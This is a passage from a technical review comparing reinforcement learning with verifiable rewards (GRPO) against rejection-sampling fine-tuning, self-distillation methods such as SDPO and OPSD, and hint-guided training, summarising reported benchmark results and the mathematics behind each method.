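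The 1.5B base model gained less from imitating correct answers by QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, than from imitating those of the RL model of its own size, though it saw at most four QwQ-32B answers per question instead of eight. Training on QwQ-32B's answers to questions the base model had already solved at least once raised its accuracy from 60% to 68%. The trained model's advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew, as it does after RLVR.

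### A comparison with a tuned version of RFT

Kim and colleagues used the same training settings for all their imitation runs, so a better-tuned RFT might have done better. Chaudhry (2026) addressed this in *Is It RL or Data?*, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base. Chaudhry tuned RFT over 27 runs, nine for each set of training problems, but used one published recipe for GRPO almost unchanged. Chaudhry also committed to hypotheses and a success criterion before training began.

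The problems are chains of simple operations on whole numbers. In one, the solver takes the even numbers from 3 to 51 that are divisible by 8, squares each one, reverses the digits of each square, and finds the lower of the two middle values (652). Chaudhry sorted the problems by how many of the base model's eight sampled answers were correct, and built three training sets: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 from the mixed set that the model had solved in some but not all of its eight attempts. For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per problem from the base model once, while GRPO sampled new answers at each of 300 steps.

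The test had 300 new problems, a third of them hard, and the base model's greedy answers were right on 67.3%. The results after training are averages over three runs:

| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Only the comparison in the last row was planned in advance. In that comparison, GRPO sampled 19,200 answers and RFT sampled 14,016, but the lead was similar on the other two sets, where both methods sampled 19,200.

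RFT hardly changed the accuracy of the model's greedy answers, but it raised the accuracy of answers sampled at temperature 1 from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. A control run, in which GRPO rewarded the model for finishing with a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3% on sampled answers. Better formatting could therefore explain all of RFT's gain on sampled answers, but it can't explain GRPO's lead, because the control run's greedy accuracy fell below the base model's.

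Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, which the base model had solved at most once in eight samples. The base model's greedy accuracy on these problems was 29.0%, and after RFT it was between 23.3% and 29.7%. GRPO raised it to 58.0% when training on the mixed set and to 40.7% when training on easy problems alone.

GRPO's gain still came from making the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%, a difference of one or two problems. RFT did not make the model reliable in this way, although it had the same occasional successes on the training problems to learn from.

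One possible reason for the gap is that Chaudhry's RFT kept every correct answer, so easy problems dominated its training data. Hard problems made up about a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 training answers. Limiting the number of answers per problem might have narrowed the gap but probably wouldn't have closed it, because RFT still fell well short when Kim and colleagues set such a limit.

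Chaudhry had predicted that training RFT on only the 73 sometimes-solved problems, which give GRPO something to learn from at the start, would recover most of GRPO's advantage. If that advantage came from skipping the other problems, RFT should have benefited from skipping them too. Instead, it scored 2.7 points lower than when trained on the full mixed set.

Sampling fresh answers helped more. Running RFT for three rounds, each time sampling from the model trained in the previous round, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. This estimate is rough because retesting a model on a different machine could change its score by as much as 2.3 points, and the three-round version also trained on more answers. The other 7.7 points could come from learning from wrong answers, sampling 300 times instead of three, GRPO's higher learning rate or its larger number of answers. The experiment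 doesn't separate these possible causes.

The study used one model, one kind of synthetic problem, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. GRPO also made the model write longer answers, and more of them hit the token limit and scored zero. This doesn't change the result on the main test, where GRPO would still have led by 7.8 points on the 73 problems even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong. On a set of longer problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of the GRPO models' answers, too many to draw a conclusion.

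### Imitating fresh answers

Imitation does much better when the model keeps producing new answers to imitate. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested a method called RAFT. In each round, the current model writes four answers to each of 1,024 problems and is then trained on the correct ones. Their stronger version, RAFT++, also clips large changes, as GRPO does, and corrects for the model having changed slightly since it wrote the round's answers.

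Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from a collection of about 860,000 raised its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3% with RAFT, 56.1% with RAFT++ and 56.3% with GRPO. A 3B Llama model scored 13.1% before training, 27.6% with RAFT++ and 28.4% with GRPO. RAFT++, which trains only on the model's correct answers, therefore achieved about 99% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and about 95% on the Llama model.

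*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that divides each answer's score by the group's mean reward, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. This weights problems equally, as imitating correct answers would. Wrong answers still enter the calculation, but mainly to reduce noise. The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The method matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks they report in detail, and in seven of eight cases it also improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO model. Imitating correct answers is therefore not a poor goal in itself, provided the answers come from the current model.

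Chaudhry suggests that this explains much of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model in every round and had hundreds of thousands of problems, whereas Chaudhry's basic RFT made four or eight passes over answers to at most 100 problems. A model trained repeatedly on so few answers can memorize them, as Kim and colleagues' 1.5B model seems to have done with its training questions. Chaudhry did not test RFT with new answers at every step, so the two results are compatible.

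Sampling fresh answers doesn't always make RFT match GRPO, however. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. Another language model judged the answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 36.7% with RFT that repeatedly sampled from the latest model, and to 46.4% with GRPO. RFT achieved 44% of GRPO's gain on Qwen2.5-7B and only 18% on OLMo-2-7B. Here too, the base models came close to the trained ones when given 256 attempts.

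The same study shows why one round of sampling can miss useful training questions. For about 18% of the training questions, none of 128 answers from the starting model was correct, so RFT would have had nothing to imitate for those questions. But GRPO trained only on such questions recovered 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 31% for an equal number of questions that the model usually got right. Correct answers occasionally appeared during training, and GRPO reinforced them.

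### What wrong answers contribute

When both methods train on fresh answers, the main remaining difference is that GRPO also trains against mistakes. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down and was overtaken. Over the same period, the RAFT++ model's answers became much less varied. Xiong and colleagues think the model had stopped exploring other ways to solve the problems. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, kept the answers more varied and improved RAFT++'s later results, which supports their explanation.

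Some wrong answers can harm training. Xiong and colleagues also tried a simple policy gradient that scores answers +1 or −1 without comparing them with the group's average. With this method, training on a group with no correct answers lowers the probability of every answer in it. Leaving out such groups improved training more than any other change they tested. GRPO ignores these groups automatically, which stops it learning from the hardest problems but also avoids the harmful signal.

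Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, separated the contributions of right and wrong answers. They argue that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward amounts to repeated fine-tuning on filtered answers, provided the fine-tuning also lowers the probability of the wrong ones. They tested this on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. All versions sampled from the current model:

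| Trained on | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 51.7% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3% | 76.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 55.7% | 76.4% | 37.9% | 65.9% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 78.2% | 37.7% | 71.4% |

The methods score within about four points of each other on GSM8K. But the smaller Qwen model and a 7B model already trained to answer mathematics questions both have base scores of 0.07%, which is too low to reflect their ability at grade-school arithmetic. The checker probably failed to find their answers. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning the answer format, which any of these methods can teach, so the close results are weaker evidence about reasoning than they appear to be.

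The methods differ more clearly on Countdown. Training only against mistakes failed completely because the models gave almost no correct answers to begin with. Adding wrong answers to the correct ones in training raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 12 points but lowered the 0.5B model's by six. A 3B Llama model scored between 55% and 57% whether it was trained on correct answers only, on both, or with GRPO. Whether a model needs to train on its mistakes seems to depend on the model and the task, and these experiments are too few to establish a rule.

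The results make it risky to infer a training method from an outcome. Nearly all of GRPO's gain in Chaudhry's experiment came from redistribution, but the same base model's greedy accuracy barely changed when it was trained on its own correct answers.

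## Whether a model can teach itself when shown the solution or feedback

GRPO and RFT train a model using only whether its answer was right. Yet a program that crashes produces an error message, and many collections of mathematics problems include worked solutions. Privileged self-distillation, the third sense of "self-distillation", tries to use this extra information. The model trains to match the predictions it makes when it can see the information. Two groups proposed versions for reasoning problems in January 2026. Hübotter and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, called theirs Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, called theirs On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD).

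### How the model becomes its own teacher

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The model first answers as the student, seeing only the problem. The software then builds a second prompt that adds the reference solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, so the answer is 14) and asks the model to solve the problem in its own way. As with the function that wrongly included n, the software uses the longer prompt to recompute the probability of each token in the student's answer, and the model doesn't write a second one. This is much faster than writing because the text already exists, so one pass through the network covers every position.

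This gives two probability distributions for the next token at every point in the same answer, one from the student's prompt and one from the teacher's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them, and SDPO's loss adds up the gaps along the answer:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

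$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here x is the problem, y with the subscript <t is the answer before token t, f is the extra information, and v ranges over the possible next tokens. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so the student moves towards the teacher.

Suppose that at the upper limit of that function's list, the student gives "n + 1" a probability of 0.8 and "n" a probability of 0.2, counting each as one token. The teacher, which sees the feedback "Don't include n", gives the reverse. The KL divergence is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. It is 0 where student and teacher give the same probabilities. The update lowers the probability of "n + 1" and raises that of "n", although the student never wrote "n". GRPO could have reinforced "n" directly only if a correct answer in the group had contained it.

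The teacher has the same parameters as the student, so it has no skill that the student lacks. The method depends on the model being better at following a solution or an error message than at solving the problem unaided. When it is, the teacher's probabilities can show where the mistake is and what to write instead, even if every attempt in the group has failed.

SDPO shows the teacher the environment's feedback and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that attempt too. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's during training, because always using the student's latest parameters made training unstable. OPSD needs a dataset with worked solutions and keeps the teacher frozen at the starting model. It also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, which penalises the student most for giving a low probability to tokens that the teacher gives a high probability. On AIME 2025,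 this direction raised a 1.7B model's accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% in 50 steps, compared with 37.5% for the other direction.

### The reported gains

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 131 competition-style programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, which date from early 2025. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the final score used all of them. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many answers. It still beat GRPO, though by less, when its token scores were averaged into a single score for each answer, so part of the gain came from the feedback itself and part from locating the mistake.

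In science and tool-use tasks, the environment reported only whether an answer was right, so the researchers showed the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. For these tasks, they tested the models on separate questions. Across two models and five subjects, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The largest gap was in chemistry, where OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, both models scored higher with GRPO.

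SDPO's lead over GRPO on programming grew with model size. The lead was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and clear at 8B. On the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this pattern to larger models being better at using information in their prompts, which makes them better teachers.

They also used SDPO to search for solutions to single problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves. The model made 16 attempts at a problem, trained on the feedback and tried again. On the nine hardest problems, 64 attempts by the base model had less than a 3% chance of including a solution. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found one in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the base model. A long conversation in which the model could read earlier feedback managed 35.6%. (These figures leave out problems that no method solved, so they would be lower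 on an unselected set.)

The base model failed one of the nine problems in all 2,750 attempts, and SDPO first solved it after 321. This is a capability gain at k = 2,750, on a problem where GRPO would very probably have had nothing to learn from. However, it was the only problem that SDPO solved and repeated sampling didn't. On 78% of the hard problems in this experiment, the teacher's accuracy started at exactly zero, so seeing feedback once wasn't enough to solve them. The solutions came from many rounds of partial correction.

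Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another school competition, and reported these average scores:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO, best score | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
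| 8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The gain is large only for the smallest model. For the other two, OPSD beats GRPO only if the researchers use the test scores to choose its best checkpoint. OPSD used far less text, with one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight of up to 16,000 for GRPO. The reduction in computing time is smaller. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of research on the method, cites a measurement in which one OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO step 11.2 at an equal budget, so OPSD can save time only by needing fewer steps.

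### SDPO on new programming problems

SDPO's programming score came from the same 131 problems the model had trained on. In October 2026, Adhinarta and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, repeated the experiment with half the problems kept out of training. They trained each of three models four times with each method. After 200 steps, accuracy had changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | SDPO, training problems with unseen test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
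|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The first column shows that SDPO learned programs that work, not just programs that pass the test cases it trained on, but only for the training problems. It also produced fewer different programs per problem than GRPO. SDPO did lead on the training problems after 80 steps, roughly where Hübotter and colleagues stopped, so the original comparison was accurate for that length of training. With the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO on the training problems too after about 160 steps.

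There are only about 65 new problems, so each is worth 1.5 points, and the Qwen models' losses equal less than two problems. OLMo's loss is too large to dismiss for that reason. GRPO improved all three models on new problems, while SDPO improved none of them. The criticism doesn't affect the search on single hard problems, where the only aim is to solve that one problem.

Adhinarta and colleagues also repeated the science and tool-use experiments with Qwen3-8B. On new questions from the subject used in training, SDPO and GRPO finished almost level, at 66.1% and 67.0%. Hübotter and colleagues had reported the best score within five hours of training, which would hide any later decline. Training on one of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy on subjects not used in training by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. After SDPO training on physics, accuracy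 on tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, with wide variation between runs. After training on tool use, average accuracy on the sciences rose by 0.9 points with SDPO and fell by 2.1 with GRPO.

### What the worked solution adds to OPSD

OPSD's tests used new problems from the start, so its gains need a different explanation. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a direct mode, in which they don't. Zhao and colleagues had the student write in direct mode but put the teacher in thinking mode. The teacher also saw the solution, so either difference could have produced the gains.

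Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two separately. They gave the teacher the right solution, the solution to a different problem, or none at all. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three competitions, with each trained model tested in both modes:

| What the teacher saw | Thinking teacher, thinking test | Thinking teacher, direct test | Direct teacher, thinking test | Direct teacher, direct test |
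|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 65.0% | 33.1% | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| Another problem's solution | 65.1% | 33.2% | 64.9% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 65.3% | 44.6% | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| (Before training) | 63.1% | 19.3% | 63.1% | 19.3% |

Showing the teacher the right solution never gives the best result in any column. The one large gain appears when the teacher is in thinking mode and the student is tested in direct mode, and it is largest when the teacher sees no solution. The gain arises because the student learns to think at length in direct mode, as it already could in thinking mode. After training with a thinking teacher, up to 70% of direct-mode answers contained a stray marker for the end of a thinking block, and answers were about three to six times as long as before. The full title of *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* describes such teachers as "thinking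 switches".

The 1.7B model is a partial exception. With thinking turned on for both the teacher and the test, it scored 34.4% before training. After training, it scored 41.8% when the teacher's prompt included the right solution, 41.0% when it included another problem's solution, and 39.7% when it included none. Including a worked solution helped, but it made little difference whether the solution was for the right problem.

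Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tried to find out what kind of text helps. They kept both copies of Qwen3-4B in direct mode, so that nothing could come from a change of mode, and averaged over the same competitions:

| What the teacher saw | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Right solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
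| One algebra example containing an error, used throughout | 29.6% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| (Before training) | 18.7% |

Showing the model a substantial piece of mathematical writing seems to make its predictions a better training target, even if the writing has nothing to do with the problem and contains a mistake. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

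Their results also conflict with the reproduction on how much the method helps without a change of mode. With Qwen3-8B in direct mode throughout, they measured a rise from 20.4% to 31.1% when the teacher saw the right solution, while Adhinarta and colleagues found no appreciable gain in that setting. Both groups found that the right solution is unnecessary, but *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison in which the solution accounted for part of the improvement in some settings.

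### The ideal teacher

Training towards a teacher improves the student only if the teacher's predictions differ from the student's in the right way. The standard argument for self-distillation assumes that showing the model a solution brings it close to an ideal teacher. Its distribution is the one that came up with power sampling, as the best result of rewarding a model while penalising drift, but with the current student in place of the base model:

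$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here π is the student, R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and then rescales, so the relative probabilities of correct answers are the same for the ideal teacher as for the student. With β = 1, if the student succeeds 10% of the time, the ideal teacher succeeds about 23% of the time.

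Adhinarta and colleagues prove that moving towards this teacher is the same as following the policy gradient. The logarithm of π/π* is log Z − R/β, so the gradient of the KL divergence is

$$\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\log Z - R/\beta)\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla p$$

The log Z term vanishes because ∇log π averages to zero, which leaves the policy gradient ∇p. Training reduces the divergence, so it steps along +∇p. The reverse divergence that OPSD uses gives the same direction.

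An ideal teacher would therefore train the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning. Its estimate of that direction would be less noisy, because it scores every token and doesn't need the student to succeed by chance first. It also can't give any probability to an answer that the student gives zero probability.

A real teacher given one solution may favour answers that resemble it and penalise correct answers that use another method. To measure how far real teachers are from the ideal, Adhinarta and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each method's first update and the GRPO gradient on problems outside the training set. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. If the similarity is positive, a small enough step along the method's update should raise accuracy on the new problems.

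On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, GRPO's similarity was +0.12, while all six OPSD variants lay between −0.16 and −0.17. Every OPSD variant was negative across four Qwen3 sizes. On programming, SDPO's similarity was −0.17 with Qwen3-8B, compared with +0.12 for GRPO, and close to zero with the other two models. The self-distillation gradients barely changed between samples of answers, while GRPO's varied a lot. The self-teacher's signal is therefore steady, as its supporters expected, but it doesn't point towards solving new problems.

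This comparison describes only a very small first step, which doesn't determine where a whole training run will end. OPSD with a thinking teacher also had a negative similarity, yet it raised Qwen3-8B's direct-mode accuracy from 19.3% to 33.1%. With OLMo on mathematics, the similarities for GRPO and OPSD were all too close to zero to tell apart.

### Teachers that don't hesitate

On average, SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, a GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO-trained model reached the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning, but later research suggests that it has a drawback.

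A model that has seen the solution doesn't need to express doubt, so it gives words like "wait" and "maybe" a lower probability than the student does, and gives words that the solution implies a higher one. Training the student to match these probabilities therefore removes expressions of doubt. But the student won't see a solution when it works alone, and it may need to express doubt in order to notice a mistake and try another approach. Robert and Qader report that Jeonghye Kim and colleagues, a different group from the one that tested RFT, found both this loss of expressed uncertainty and a collapse in accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

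Simran Kaur and colleagues, also described in the review, found relative losses of up to 17% in models trained to think at length, but improvements in models trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. Showing the teacher a full solution helped most when answers had to be short, and the effect reversed as the length limit rose. This makes sense if doubt is useful mainly when the model has room to act on it.

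Self-distillation can also make a model less likely to find rare correct solutions. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts, from 83.6% to 78.5%. The successful attempt shown to the teacher usually follows the model's most common approach, so the teacher makes that approach even more likely and gives little support to unusual correct ones.

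Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found that after OPSD training their model began to cite a "reference solution" that nobody had shown it, and did so more often as training went on. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Their explanation is that the student can't fully match a teacher whose predictions depend on information the student can't see. Suppose half the reference solutions to a kind of problem begin by factoring and half by substitution. The teacher has seen one of these solutions, so it puts nearly all its probability on that solution's opening. The student can do no better than give each opening a 50% probability, which leaves a gap of log 2, or about 0.69, that training can't close. Individual updates still push the student to guess the hidden solution from the problem alone.

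### Combining the reward with the self-teacher

Yang and colleagues' remedy, called RLSD, keeps GRPO's advantage A and uses the teacher only to divide the credit among tokens:

$$\text{credit for token } t = A \times \text{clip}\!\left(\left(\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{student}}}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.55 and the student gives it 0.50, the ratio is 1.1. The token then gets 10% more credit than under GRPO if the answer is correct, and about 9% less blame if it is wrong. The factor is always positive, so only the checker's verdict determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely.

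RLSD was tested on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, using five benchmarks outside the training set. Average accuracy was 51.5% before training, 53.9% with GRPO, 52.5% with OPSD, 52.7% with SDPO and 56.2% with RLSD. Adding the GRPO and OPSD losses together gave 52.9%. Only one model was tested, and RLSD's 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large given how little the teacher can change. The teacher's influence on each token's credit starts at half strength and fades to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, leaving plain GRPO for the rest. Even at its strongest, it changes a token's credit by at most 10%. Other groups would need to reproduce the gain before it could count as strong evidence.

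Another fix is to train the teacher as well. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) starts from a token-by-token version of the ideal teacher, which raises a token's probability according to how much that token improves the student's chance of success. In the paper's method, JOLT, the model also attempts each problem as the teacher, with access to the extra information. Training rewards it for success and penalizes it for departing from what the student would write. The penalty discourages shortcuts that depend on having seen the solution. A variant, JOLT+, also rewards the student's own attempts.

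Ardywibowo and colleagues report that JOLT+ beat GRPO by 4.2 points on MATH, 3.0 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 9.9 on AppWorld, which tests operating apps. The LiveCodeBench gain is evidence of a general improvement only if the test problems were absent from training, a condition that SDPO's original result failed to meet. Ardywibowo and colleagues' proof covers an ideal teacher and a fixed student. It doesn't extend to JOLT itself, where the teacher and student share parameters and every update changes both.

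The choice of information given to the teacher also matters when self-distillation is combined with GRPO. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that OPSD and GRPO together beat GRPO alone when the teacher is given the most effective of several kinds of information. Some of that information came from successful attempts by expert models, so the student wasn't learning only from itself. Hübotter and colleagues had already tried a mixture of SDPO and GRPO that gave GRPO's advantage 90% of the weight. It did much better than SDPO alone on the 0.6B model and slightly worse on the 8B model, but they measured both results on the programming problems used in training.

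When every attempt fails, whether the model still learns depends on how the method combines the two signals. RLSD multiplies the teacher's adjustment by GRPO's advantage, which is zero in an all-failed group, so the model learns nothing from that group. JOLT+ adds the two signals, so the student still gets an update, but the self-teacher alone determines its direction.

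## What hints and worked solutions add when every attempt fails

Extra information can also help a model while it is writing an answer. If every attempt at a problem fails without a hint, the training program can add one to the prompt and let the model try again. Some of the new attempts may succeed, which gives GRPO successful answers to reinforce. Unlike in privileged self-distillation, the reward still depends on whether the answer passes the checker.

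Nath and colleagues built Guide, a method of this kind, after finding that most of RLVR's progress came from making models more likely to give correct answers they could already sometimes produce, which they call "self-distillation". They reasoned that if hints let a model solve more problems at least once, training could make those correct answers more likely too.

### How Guide works

In the GRPO version, the model first writes a group of answers to each problem without a hint. If any answer is correct, training continues as usual. If all fail, the model writes a second group of the same size with a hint in the prompt, and GRPO computes advantages over both groups together. Suppose all eight answers without a hint fail and four of the eight with a hint succeed. The mean reward is then 0.25, and each success gets an advantage of about +1.73.

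GPT-4o wrote the hints in advance from each problem and its human-written solution. It was instructed to write three to five hints, from general to direct, without calculations that would do the work for the model. In one problem, the model must find the value of (a¹² − 4096)/(64a⁶), given that a²/4 − 4/a² = 3. The hints are to look for a factorisation and to substitute x = a²/4. The model must then work out for itself that the condition becomes x − 1/x = 3 and the expression becomes x³ − 1/x³, which equals 3³ + 3 × 3 = 36.

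The model won't have hints when it works alone, so Guide multiplies the credit for each token by an importance weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{problem, earlier tokens})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{problem, hint, earlier tokens})}$$

The weight's numerator is the current model's probability of the token without the hint, and its denominator is the probability with which the model generated the token. If the model starts the substitution with probability 0.6 with the hint and 0.03 without it, the weight is 0.05, so that token gets a twentieth of the usual credit. After the substitution, the next lines of algebra are about as likely with the hint as without it, so their weights are close to 1.

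Nath and colleagues removed GRPO's usual clipping because it made training diverge after about 50 steps. They explain that hinted tokens tend to have small weights, which clipping artificially raises. Under the standard rule, however, this happens only in wrong answers, where clipping replaces a weight of 0.05, for example, with a constant 0.8. A constant has no gradient, so the token no longer affects the update. Correct hinted answers would then keep raising probabilities while many wrong ones stopped lowering them, which may be the real cause of the instability.

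### A small gain, partly from a few AIME problems

Nath and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on 93,700 mathematics problems, then repeated the comparison with a longer context and a 32B model. They tested every model without hints and averaged over seven benchmarks:

| Model and context length | Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4,000 tokens | none | 38.4% | 58.1% |
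| | imitating the human solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| | GRPO | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| | Guide | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| | Guide, hints always given | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| 7B, 8,000 tokens | GRPO | 49.3% | 68.4% |
| | Guide | 49.6% | 72.2% |
| 32B, 8,000 tokens | GRPO | 52.9% | 71.8% |
| | Guide | 56.3% | 74.1% |

The two small AIME sets again strongly affect these averages. Within 16 attempts, the 7B model with the shorter context solved 14 of the AIME 2025 problems after Guide and nine after GRPO. That five-problem difference accounts for about three quarters of Guide's lead in average pass@16. On the other six benchmarks, the lead averages only 0.8 points. At 32B, more than half of Guide's lead in average pass@1 comes from AIME 2024. With the longer context, the 7B Guide model was 10 points behind GRPO on AIME 2024 but 9 points ahead on AMC, so the two methods had almost the same average pass@1.

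When every problem counts equally, Guide led in pass@1 by 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9 points in the three comparisons. It also did better on OlympiadBench each time, by up to 6.5 points. The gain is probably real, but small. Training the model to imitate the same human solutions was much less useful and left its pass@16 lower than before training.

### The theory predicts no gain at zero

Nath and colleagues offer a theorem for why Guide should beat GRPO. For a small update of size η, the predicted extra improvement is

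$$\eta \sum_{\text{problems}} (1-p)^k \,\tilde{A}\, p$$

Here p is the success rate without a hint, k is the number of plain attempts, and Ã is the average advantage of the hinted answers. The first factor is the chance that all the plain attempts fail. It grows as problems get harder, while the last factor shrinks. If Ã stays the same, the product is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), or about 11% for groups of eight. At a success rate of 0.1%, the product is about 1/44 of that maximum, and at 0% it is zero. The theorem therefore predicts that hints mostly speed up learning on problems the model already solves occasionally, which counts as redistribution.

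The importance weight has the same consequence. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, calculate its average over correct hinted answers, treating each answer as a whole. If q is the success rate with the hint, then

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{\pi(y \mid \text{hint})}{q} \times \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y \mid \text{hint})} = \frac{p}{q}$$

If the model's success rate is 0.1% without the hint (p) and 50% with it (q), a hinted success keeps on average 1/500 of its credit, while the penalty for a hinted failure roughly doubles. If the model could never write a correct answer without the hint, a hinted success would get no credit.

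In practice, both methods weight each token separately, so a low weight on one token doesn't reduce the credit for the others. In the algebra example, the token that starts the substitution loses 95% of its credit, but the steps after it keep most of theirs. The model can therefore learn to finish the problem, and may later solve it without help if it happens to start the substitution once. Guide also multiplies the weights by a factor that favours unlikely tokens. The theorem covers neither the separate weights nor this factor, so training may work better on very hard problems than the theorem predicts.

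Agrawal and colleagues tested their weighted version on 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. For each problem, they chose the hint from five opening portions of the reference solution, using the shortest one that led to at least one success in eight tries. The untrained model solved 4.7% of these problems within 16 new attempts, so some of the original failures were bad luck. Training with plain GRPO raised this to 7.0%, and training with the weighted version raised it to 14.8%, a difference of about 46 problems. On other mathematics problems, average pass@1 was 31.7% with the weighted version and 27.8% with GRPO.

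The weight seems to hurt performance on the hardest problems, at least for smaller models. In a single-run comparison, a 3B model trained on hinted prompts without the weight solved 14.3% of the hard training problems within 16 attempts, compared with 9.4% for one trained on the same prompts with it. The model trained with the weight did slightly better on other problems. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves out the weight and relies on the skill carrying over to prompts without hints. *Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that such updates can make a model better at solving problems with hints than without them. To address this, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hints and scores them partly on how well the successes carry over to prompts without hints.

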